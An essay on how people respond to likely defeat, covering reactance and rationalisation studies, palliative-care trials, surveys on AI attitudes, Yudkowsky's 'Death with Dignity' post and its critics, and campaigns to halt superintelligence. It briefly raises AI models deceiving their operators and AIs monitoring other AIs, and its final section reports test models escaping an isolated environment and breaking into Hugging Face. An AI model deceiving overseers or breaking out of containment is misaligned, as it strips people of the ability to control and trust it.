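Experiments can isolate what the certainty of losing does to people, which historians can't do because they can't repeat 1812 with croppers who were sure they would lose. The stakes in experiments are usually much lower. Psychologists tell some people that a restriction is certain and others that it is only likely, then compare how much each group minds.

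Two theories make opposite predictions about how people respond to a restriction. Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, holds that when something threatens a freedom, people feel an urge to defend it and value it more. In an early experiment, people who learned that they could not choose a particular record as a gift rated it much more desirable. Research on rationalisation suggests instead that people come to think better of an outcome once they are stuck with it.

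### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that each theory applies to a different situation. People rationalise a restriction that is certain, but react against one they might still avoid.

The first study tested 76 undergraduates online. Everyone read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety, and a control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

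The table compares the second and third groups with the control group. The numbers are standardised coefficients, where 0 means no difference and a positive number means a more favourable view of the lower limits. The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect.

| | All students | Frequent drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut certain | +0.26 (p = .04) | +0.41 (p = .02) |
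| Cut likely | −0.18 (p = .06) | −0.40 (p = .02) |

Among all students, the reactance result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. Students who seldom drove showed neither effect, which fits the theory because they had little freedom to lose. But each group had only about 25 people, and studies this small often overestimate the size of any clear effect they find.

Another possible explanation for the result is that people may infer that a law is good when it is certain to pass, because it has evidently met little opposition. To address this, the second study told half of its 258 American participants about the United States and the other half about India. Some read that a ban on using a phone while driving would definitely come into effect. Others read that officials might still vote against it, and that the chance of this was either "quite small" or "reasonable".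 The control group read only about the dangers of phoning while driving.

When the ban applied to the United States, people who thought it was certain cared less about using a phone while driving than the control group did, and people who thought it was only likely cared more. Bans in India had no significant effect, although they gave participants the same clues about whether the law was a good one. The published statistics imply that this difference between the countries explains about 9% of the variation in answers, usually considered a medium-sized effect in psychology.

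It made no detectable difference whether the chance of escaping the ban was small or reasonable. If that is right, even a slim chance is enough to provoke resistance, and the big change comes when the chance disappears. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) describes a theory that would explain this, in which people put more effort into something they value as it gets harder, until it becomes impossible, and then they stop.

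This is a problem for the break-even formula, which treats the values of freedom and submission as fixed while the odds change. Suppose someone values freedom at 100, submission at 60 and defeat at 0, so the break-even chance is 60%. If a possible way out makes them value freedom at 120 and submission at 40, the break-even chance drops to 33%. If they become convinced that they will lose, and so value freedom at 90 and submission at 75, it rises to 83%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how telling people that they cannot win may make submission seem less bad as well as lower their estimate of the odds. That would make O'Sullivan's complaint about technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable more serious, since those leaders could create some of the acceptance they predict.

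Once resistance has become impossible, it seems that people who really mind a loss less are better off, and there is nothing to correct. But the participants in these studies changed their ratings within minutes of reading a paragraph, before they had any experience of living under the new rule, so their new ratings are a poor reason to give up a fight they could still win.

Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when the restrictions are certain. They give the example of a state announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. They also suggest that their theory might help explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, where people who had put up with a regime that seemed permanent saw similar regimes fall. Their two small studies about driving offer little support for this idea.

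### Later tests of rationalisation

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same thing outside the laboratory by surveying people just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it had started, though Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that only 29 people answered before the ban and 50 after. When a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios took effect in Ontario, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places than they had said earlier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

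Americans also viewed Donald Trump's presidency more positively in the three days after his first inauguration than before it. This included people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he performed badly at the ceremony. Everybody already knew that he was going to be president, so certainty can't be the whole explanation. Laurin's data suggest that attitudes improved because the presidency had started to feel real.

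The largest study supports the general pattern but explains it differently. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports an analysis of surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). In the experiments, half the participants read that a measure was about to start, and the other half read that it had been in place for a year. People objected more to measures that had not started yet.

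Granulo and colleagues think this is because people focus on their own losses before a change and on society's gains afterwards. When the researchers stressed the benefits in advance, people objected less. On this account, people who come to accept a change need not be deceiving themselves, because the benefits may be real. But the effect should be weaker when a change has few benefits for the people who bear it. The Crow, for example, had much less to appreciate in the loss of their land than a smoker has in a restaurant's cleaner air.

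Other results fit the theory less well. Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019), in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, told 109 students in Salzburg about a scheme to make their university greener. The scheme was described as voluntary, compulsory, or compulsory for a six-month trial followed by a review. The theory predicts reactance to the trial version, because students could still hope to get rid of it, but neither compulsory version provoked significantly more than the voluntary one. A second study, with 65 students, found more reactance to a provisional compulsory scheme but did not test a permanent one.

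Resistance also depends on attention and prior wishes. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and colleagues found that people favoured such policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. *Reactance revisited*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, found that making the vaccine compulsory provoked less reactance in people who already intended to have it.

An older experiment suggests that people start to accept an outcome before it is certain. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave 288 people different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win (*Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, 2002). Those who cared about the result found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely. By the logic of the phone-ban study, they should have disliked an unwelcome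 victory more when it seemed more likely. But an election result doesn't forbid anyone to do anything, so it may not arouse reactance in the same way.

Cognitive dissonance theory, one of the theories behind rationalisation, holds that people who act against their own views feel uncomfortable and often change their views to match. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of a classic test of the theory in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people, some of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose to write the essay will change their minds more, but the researchers found no such difference. The experiment did not test what happens when a restriction is certain, but Laurin and colleagues had cited dissonance research in support of their theory.

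There is good evidence that opposition to ordinary policies softens once they are in force. The evidence that people switch sharply from resistance to acceptance when they lose hope is much weaker. It comes mainly from a few hundred people's opinions about driving, so it may not apply to wars or AI.

### Learned helplessness

People can also stop resisting without coming to like the outcome. The best-known research on this began with dogs in the 1960s. Two of the psychologists who did it later decided that they had explained it backwards, as they and a colleague recount in *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023).

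Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks, which ended only when its partner pressed the panel. A third group received no shocks. The researchers then put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs in the second group failed to learn to jump, while those in the other two groups learned.

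Since the shocks were identical, Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference and expected the same in the new box. They called this learned helplessness. They also found that dogs that had first received shocks they could stop did not become helpless after later shocks they couldn't stop.

In 2016, after years of research on rats' brains, Maier and Seligman reversed the explanation. Prolonged shock itself causes passivity by strongly activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. If a rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, its prefrontal cortex detects this and calms those cells. Passivity is therefore the default, and animals instead learn that they have control. This learning also changes how the brain responds to later shocks, which explains why earlier experience of control protected the dogs.

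The revision affects how to interpret people who do not resist. Under the original theory, they have learned from experience, rightly or wrongly, that resistance is useless. Under the new one, prolonged suffering might make them passive even if they have never judged their chances. Their passivity would then be weak evidence that the fight was hopeless, and even weaker evidence that they approved of the outcome.

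These experiments might also mean that early success teaches people that their actions can work, so a union that has won a small dispute may be readier to fight a large one. But that is a large extrapolation from experiments on dogs in a box. Most of the later brain research used male rats, and the early human studies used loud noises and unsolvable anagrams. Rats that could stop the shocks had the same rise in stress hormones as rats that couldn't, so control did not simply make the shocks less unpleasant.

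### Low hopes and radical action

Hopelessness does not always lead to acceptance or passivity, as the fighting in the Warsaw ghetto shows. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) found that it sometimes goes with more extreme action. They surveyed 332 students in Germany during protests there, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantages, and 466 Muslims in Britain about British foreign policy.

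People who thought their group could achieve its aims were more willing to take part in accepted forms of protest, such as demonstrations. Those who doubted it were more likely to favour actions that break society's rules, including violence. Anger was associated mainly with ordinary protest, and contempt for the other side with radical action. Angry people may still want the other side to change and to reconcile with them, but people who feel contempt have little interest in reconciling.

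These surveys measured attitudes only once, so they can't show that low hopes cause radicalism. Radicals may be more cynical in general. By contrast, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues (2021) report that people who justified radical action after a court ruling had more faith in their group's power.

The conflict may arise partly because people are hopeless about different things. Someone who thinks petitions are useless but sabotage works may choose sabotage simply as the better method. That describes many of the Luddites, who had petitioned Parliament before they broke machines and sometimes won higher pay by breaking them. The Warsaw fighters, by contrast, expected no method to save them and acted for honour, a motive that does not depend on the odds.

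Laurin's results and Tausch's may also be true of different people. Tausch and colleagues studied groups with serious grievances, whereas anyone who had rationalised a loss would have little grievance left to report. Being sure of losing might lead most people to accept the loss. Those who find it too abhorrent to accept might become more radical, and a few radicals can start a fight that affects everyone.

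### Terminal illness

Doctors have run randomised trials that bear on how continuing to fight incurable cancer affects patients. In the best known, published in 2010, Jennifer Temel and colleagues enrolled 151 people recently diagnosed with lung cancer that had spread. All of them received normal cancer treatment. Half also saw a palliative-care team from the start, which worked to relieve pain and other symptoms and helped with decisions about treatment.

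| | Early palliative care | Normal care only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life after 12 weeks, out of 136 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Symptoms of depression | 16% | 38% |
| Aggressive treatment at the end of life | 33% | 54% |
| Median survival | 11.6 months | 8.9 months |

In the trial, aggressive treatment meant having chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, or entering a hospice only in the last three days or not at all. Patients treated less aggressively lived longer on average.

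This result counts against the assumption that a patient who refuses the last round of chemotherapy always dies sooner. It doesn't show that stopping treatment prolongs life, because the researchers did not randomly choose patients to stop chemotherapy. The palliative-care group may have lived longer because the team treated their depression or caught problems early.

Temel and colleagues also asked the patients whether they thought their cancer was curable. At the start, about a third did. Patients who saw the palliative-care team were more likely to have an accurate view later. Within that group, 9% of those with an accurate view had intravenous chemotherapy near the end of life, compared with 50% of the rest. Knowing that they could not be cured seems to have led many patients to choose against chemotherapy, although those who accepted their prognosis may also have been less inclined towards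 it to begin with.

Later trials make the survival result less certain. Marie Bakitas and colleagues (2015) gave 207 patients with advanced cancer palliative care either at once or three months later. After a year, 63% of the first group and 48% of the second were alive, but the differences in survival over the whole trial and in quality of life were not statistically significant. In 2017 a Cochrane review by Markus Haun and colleagues combined seven trials with 1,614 patients. It found a small improvement in quality of life, but its estimate of the effect on survival was too imprecise to rule out either benefit or harm.

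Even if early palliative care adds no time, a patient who refuses aggressive treatment may have given up on a cure but still want to be at home, stay clear-headed or live to see a grandchild. This is closer to Plenty Coups's adaptation than to surrender. Another patient might reasonably choose every available treatment for a small chance of another month, and the trials do not prove that choice wrong.

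The trials also show that h, the term in the break-even formula for the value of resistance in itself, can be negative, because people suffer from the struggle whether they win or lose. If winning is worth 100, yielding 40 and losing 20, the break-even chance is 25% when h is zero. If nausea and days in hospital from the treatment make h −10, it rises to 37.5%.

Unlike a human opponent, though, cancer can't be deterred, and it doesn't demand more because a patient yields. The patient also decides mostly for one person, with odds that doctors have worked out from many earlier cases. A government that compares an invasion to a terminal illness is assuming that it can predict the outcome as well as those doctors can.

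### Experiments about AI

Experiments on AI have dealt mainly with jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an imaginary politician, and others read none. Participants then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

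Among people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The link to the petition came only at the end of the survey and signing was public, which may explain some of the gap. Still, signing a petition is one of the easiest forms of political action, so opinion polls on pausing AI are a poor guide to how many people would act.

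The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, rests on these two statements, as the pessimistic statement did not have this effect. In a follow-up survey a couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues found no lasting effect on the policies people wanted.

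Telling people that AI will arrive soon does not seem to rouse them much either. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of the 2,440 American adults in an experiment that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read a forecast became modestly more worried about unemployment, but hardly changed their views on retraining or a universal basic income. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, inconsistently reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. If so, people who dismissed the early dates in 2024 might respond differently now that AI can do much more.

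Neither experiment properly tests whether certainty produces acceptance. Menon and Zhang varied when AI would arrive, not whether people could still prevent it. To test the theory, researchers would have to tell one group that AI will certainly take their jobs and another that a new law might stop it.

Beliefs about the contest may matter more than dates. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies of people who hold the zero-sum belief that any gain for AI is a loss for humans. This belief made people more averse to AI because they saw AI as a threat to human identity. They defended themselves by denying that AI was competent or refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was better than humans at a task, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

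If that holds up, a stronger opponent does not always make people readier to yield. But denying AI's competence is an odd kind of resistance, since someone who thinks AI is incompetent has less reason to campaign against it. The petition results also suggest that being averse to AI is very different from taking political action against it.

None of these experiments tests how people respond to the prospect of human extinction. People who lose a job or the right to phone while driving can get used to the loss afterwards, and Granulo's explanation depends on benefits they can notice by then, but nobody would survive extinction to get used to it. Some people might still rationalise extinction in advance, as voters did with the candidate they expected to win, but it may well be too abhorrent to rationalise. Temel's patients come closest to facing such a loss, but they could expect their families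 and the rest of humanity to outlive them.

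## Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" and its critics

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, wrote that it almost certainly would. He published the post, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that he co-founded in 2000.

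The post deals with a practical problem that the break-even formula leaves out. Even someone who accepts that any chance of survival is worth fighting for may find it hard to spend years working for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

### Why Yudkowsky expected humanity to lose

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both the science and the politics. The scientific problem, alignment, is to build AI that reliably does what people want. MIRI had worked on it for most of its history, but its last big research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Yudkowsky thought other people's work would not succeed either. For example, he wrote that Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks would at best let somebody at an AI company warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators.

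He then imagined that the managers would carry on despite the warning, because nobody could tell them how to fix the system, the evidence would be uncertain and rival companies would be close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later. He had to rule out both a technical solution and an agreement to stop, because either could save everyone.

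Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chances of survival were so low that doubling them would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop setting their hearts on survival and instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. A project would earn dignity by raising humanity's log-odds of survival. The word recalls the honour for which the Warsaw fighters died, but in Yudkowsky's technical sense an action has dignity only if it makes survival more likely.

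### What was a joke and what was not

The date confused many readers. The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling the reader to work out what is true. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment that only the title and this last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky endorsed the comment, as did Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI.

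Bensinger wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not tell its researchers how to motivate themselves. But Yudkowsky was sincere about both his gloom and his proposal for measuring effort. Bensinger took the "0%" to mean a chance so low that people could make a lot of progress and still be below 10%, though he would have been shocked to learn that Yudkowsky's own figure was one in a billion.

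Not all of Yudkowsky's colleagues were as gloomy as his title implied. About a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had answered a survey by Bensinger, putting the chance of AI going badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people may not represent the whole staff, but three of them gave humanity at least a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome.

### The arithmetic of log-odds

If p is the chance of survival, the log-odds are

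L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. Going from a 0.1% chance (odds of 1:999) to a 0.2% chance (1:499) adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% (1:1) to 67% (about 2:1). Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a 0.1% chance to about 50%.

| Bits gained, starting from 0.1% | Chance of survival | Percentage points added by the last bit |
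|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 20.4% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.7 |
| 11 | 67.2% | 16.6 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 2.8 |

Plotted against the number of bits, the chance of survival forms an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was on the flat part at the bottom.

The main technical objection is that people who want to survive should not treat all bits as equal. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% and going from 50% to 67% each add one bit, but the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the second nearly 17. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the probability of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. Project A adds one bit only in the first case, and Project B adds one bit only in the second. On average A adds 0.9 bits and B adds 0.1, so A adds nine times as much dignity. But A raises the overall chance of survival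 by only 0.09 points and B raises it by about 1.7, so anyone trying to maximise that chance should choose B.

The mistake is to average the bits. Someone who first combines the two possibilities into one overall chance, about 5%, and then calculates the log-odds will also choose B, because log-odds rise whenever the chance does.

Averaging has another strange result, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. Suppose someone thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, for an average of 0.55%. Finding out which figure is right would lower the log-odds by about 0.8 bits on average, without making survival less likely. That would be a reason to stay ignorant, but Yudkowsky wants people to face the facts.

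Yudkowsky seems to accept much of this objection. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort changes the odds most at that point. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

### Why count in bits at all?

Measuring contributions in percentage points hides how small ones can add up. The first of ten bits seems to add only 0.1 points. But if the other nine follow, humanity's chance of survival is 50.6%, instead of the 33.9% it would be without the first, so the first bit mattered as much as the last. One defence in the comments was that people should aim at survival in the long run and use log-odds as a short-term target until the odds are no longer tiny. This works well as long as other people might contribute the remaining bits, but Yudkowsky expected humanity to gain a few more bits and then die.

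Counting in bits also helps people with different forecasts work together. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose own plans the post dismissed, disagreed with most of its factual claims but liked the measure. He imagined a major research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimate falls by ten times as many percentage points as Yudkowsky's, but both see a gain of roughly one bit.

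Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit is the same amount of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten, but the number of dials matters to someone deciding whether to keep working on the lock or look for a window. People who agree on how many bits a project adds still need the odds to decide whether to do something else.

### Convenient assumptions

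People with a clever plan may reason that if it can't work everyone will die anyway, so they might as well assume it will. Yudkowsky thinks this is a serious mistake, because people who make one such assumption tend to make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact. A plan that depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has about one chance in 3,000 of working. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out unexpectedly well and people who had kept a realistic view were ready to use it.

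Someone can accept this argument and still choose Project B, which helps only if things are better than they probably are, as long as they remember there is a 90% chance that it will achieve nothing. Yudkowsky is warning about people who forget the 90%, and with it any harm their plan would do if they were wrong.

### Desperation as an excuse

Desperate people may also think that lying or violence is justified if it makes humanity even slightly more likely to survive. One commenter argued for breaking moral rules to raise the chance of survival by about 0.001 percentage points. The argument is tempting because, with over 8 billion people alive, that increase is worth more than 80,000 lives on average.

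Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument in the post itself. He wrote that extreme acts would not save the world, and that it makes no sense to give up one's ethics for nothing. If people lied about the odds, nobody would believe them later, when a real opportunity required cooperation. A commenter replied that people are bad at estimating such tiny effects and often can't tell whether an act would help or hurt. If an act is as likely to lower the chance of survival by 0.001% as to raise it, its expected benefit is zero, but it still harms its victims.

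This last argument is the most useful because it applies even to people who are sure their scheme will work, whereas Yudkowsky's point about getting nothing in return restrains only those who already expect to fail. He recognised the danger, writing that he had failed to teach some of his self-described fans what he knew.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), first published in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke it. In the discussion that followed, one participant cited the 2022 post as a warning that supporting strict treaties does not excuse other extreme ideas. A critic objected that Yudkowsky had already gone well beyond treaties, since he would attack countries that had never signed one. The critic had a point, even though governments enforcing a public rule are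 different from individuals who take up violence on their own judgement, because a state that has not agreed to the rule has little reason to regard an air strike as law enforcement.

### Playing to your outs

Within days of the post, Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) proposed a different way to think about long odds. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that would save a player who is otherwise going to lose. Suppose the player will lose next turn unless one of two particular cards comes up, and 40 cards are left in the deck. The player has only a 5% chance, but should still make whatever move wins if one of those cards appears, because trying to lose more slowly would be pointless.

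Ladish thinks playing to your outs is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better attitude, because players who are behind know they will probably lose but keep trying to win. In AI, he says, doing this may mean spending most of your time looking for outs, for instance by recruiting talented researchers or finding policies that would slow the race between companies.

The best reply to Ladish is that people working on AI, unlike card players, cannot count their outs. They may mistake a bad plan for an out, or ruin opportunities they have not noticed. For example, someone who thinks a reckless scheme is the only way to delay AI will see it as the right move, even though somebody else may have had a better idea. Another reader worried that a hundred people playing to different outs would get in each other's way.

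Ladish admits that he currently knows of no outs and is working on things a future out might need. That is close to what Yudkowsky recommends, so critics of the card-game analogy are right that it adds little guidance when the outs are unknown. But Ladish helpfully points out that when a plan needs several unlikely things to go right, someone can reasonably work on one without pretending that the others are likely.

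The critics also worried about violence, because a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves alignment. Even a few desperate people could do more harm than many sensible people could do good. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, since the Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

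### Whether the phrase sounds like surrender

When Ladish searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. The phrase usually means accepting death, and Ladish found it depressing. Yudkowsky had ruled out that meaning in his post, saying it would be ridiculous to stop fighting because giving up could not raise the odds of survival. But many people hear a slogan without reading the explanation, and this one suggests nearly the opposite of what he recommended. The cancer patients who chose palliative care could gain comfort or time by stopping treatment, but nobody gains either by letting an AI company build something lethal.

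Reports about morale are mixed. Ladish says a leading alignment researcher told him that Yudkowsky had hurt their motivation by constantly saying that every plan would fail. One reader of the post was in tears, and another said that adopting its goal would feel like giving up. But at least two readers decided to work on alignment because the post made them realise they couldn't leave the problem to experts. Bensinger suggested that people try different attitudes and keep whichever helps them.

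These stories come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show whether the post did more good than harm. But they suggest that hopelessness affects people very differently, as it did in the studies of protest.

People kept using Yudkowsky's phrase. In Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a winter gathering, the speaker recalls a year when many people started talking about death with dignity. The speaker compares their situation with that of Hal Finney, a programmer whose body was frozen after he died in 2014, in the hope that somebody might one day revive him. Prediction markets put the chance of his revival at 6%.

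### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disagreed about the odds. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and nobody has surprising new ideas. He thinks successful human projects often look messy up close, and cites the eradication of smallpox as an example.

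Karnofsky's hopeful scenario begins with AI about as capable as people. He thinks such systems might be easy to align, perhaps with fairly simple precautions such as training some AIs to look for danger in others. People could then use large numbers of these systems to do safety research, monitor other AIs and fix security flaws. If safe systems greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, humans would have a good chance of keeping control as AI improved.

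Karnofsky recognises three main ways this could fail. AI might advance rapidly past human level before anyone could use the safe systems, even human-level AI might develop harmful ambitions, or a few dangerous systems might defeat many safe ones because attacking is easier than defending. He considers each of these less than 50% likely, but together they could still make failure likely. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 22%.

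One of his reasons for hope has also weakened. He noted that the best models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results. He thought this made the models less likely to learn to deceive people, but guessed that the share of reinforcement learning would grow. Developers have since used far more of it.

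Karnofsky did not want anyone to relax. If the chance of survival is 10%, one more bit, which doubles the odds, raises it to about 18%. That gain is about 80 times what the same bit would add at 0.1%. In his view, people don't need a special measure to motivate them, because ordinary improvements in research, security and regulation already make a noticeable difference. The need for Yudkowsky's approach therefore depends mostly on whether he is right about the odds, and for doom to be nearly certain, every route like Karnofsky's would have to fail.

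### MIRI's change of strategy

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, though it continued some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Gretta Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, said more bluntly that the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut such development down worldwide.

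Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained the reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. ChatGPT, released eight months after Yudkowsky's post, had made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss extinction. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone to estimate the chance of doom. Bourgon still thought political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

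This was a large change from the 2022 post, in which Yudkowsky had written that the problem was not mainly political and that getting companies to listen would only delay the end. He had overlooked, or at least greatly underrated, what his own organisation came to see as the best remaining chance. That supports the argument, made to Ladish, that nobody knows all the outs. It also fits Yudkowsky's advice to stay realistic and be ready for a surprise, since MIRI noticed the change in public opinion and acted on it.

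One commenter on Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another, who had sneered at the 2022 post as a resignation to death, later apologised for the tone. A third defended MIRI's honesty but called the post needlessly confusing.

### The odds since 2022

MIRI's leaders remain pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, says that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. According to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, Soares thinks it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have another decade. He has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years.

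Soares's "more than 50%" could mean 51% or 99%, so it is hard to tell how close he is to Yudkowsky's 2022 view. Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, refuses to give a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Yudkowsky still rejects despair. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he says he copes by disliking drama, remembering that the end of the world is not about him, and deciding to stay sane. He doubts his methods will work for many other people. A reader, Kaj Sotala, objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do, which is hard for people whose sense of purpose depends on the world outlasting them. One answer was that staying still and dying quietly is at least a better plan than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of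 a better one can switch to it.

Some people who reject Yudkowsky's reasoning have also become more worried. An economist in Liron Shapira's *This Top Economist’s P(Doom) Just Shot* (2026) still considers the arguments that a godlike, alien superintelligence would probably kill everyone "just patently wrong", and for a long time therefore thought the danger was small. After considering AI agents and reading other people's forecasts, the economist concluded that Yudkowsky had drawn attention to the wrong scenarios and that the earlier estimate had left out more likely disasters.

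## The campaign to stop superintelligence

Before MIRI turned from research to politics in 2024, other campaigners had tried and failed to get AI companies to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

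Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody could have used the time well, because the models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone much. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write rules. Congress had still done little three and a half years later, when the Los Angeles Times published *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

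In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they explain that they mean the book's title as a warning, not a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them.

That same month, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, but they asked its head, Demis Hassabis, only to say publicly that DeepMind would stop if the other leading companies did. All three men ended their strikes without getting what they wanted.

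In October the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

The campaign attracted a lot of attention but did not slow any company. The binding rules of the period came from state legislatures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers disclose how they manage serious risks, but do not limit how fast those companies develop AI. Anthropic supported both laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

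### The companies ask to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar incidents. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and four days later Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down.

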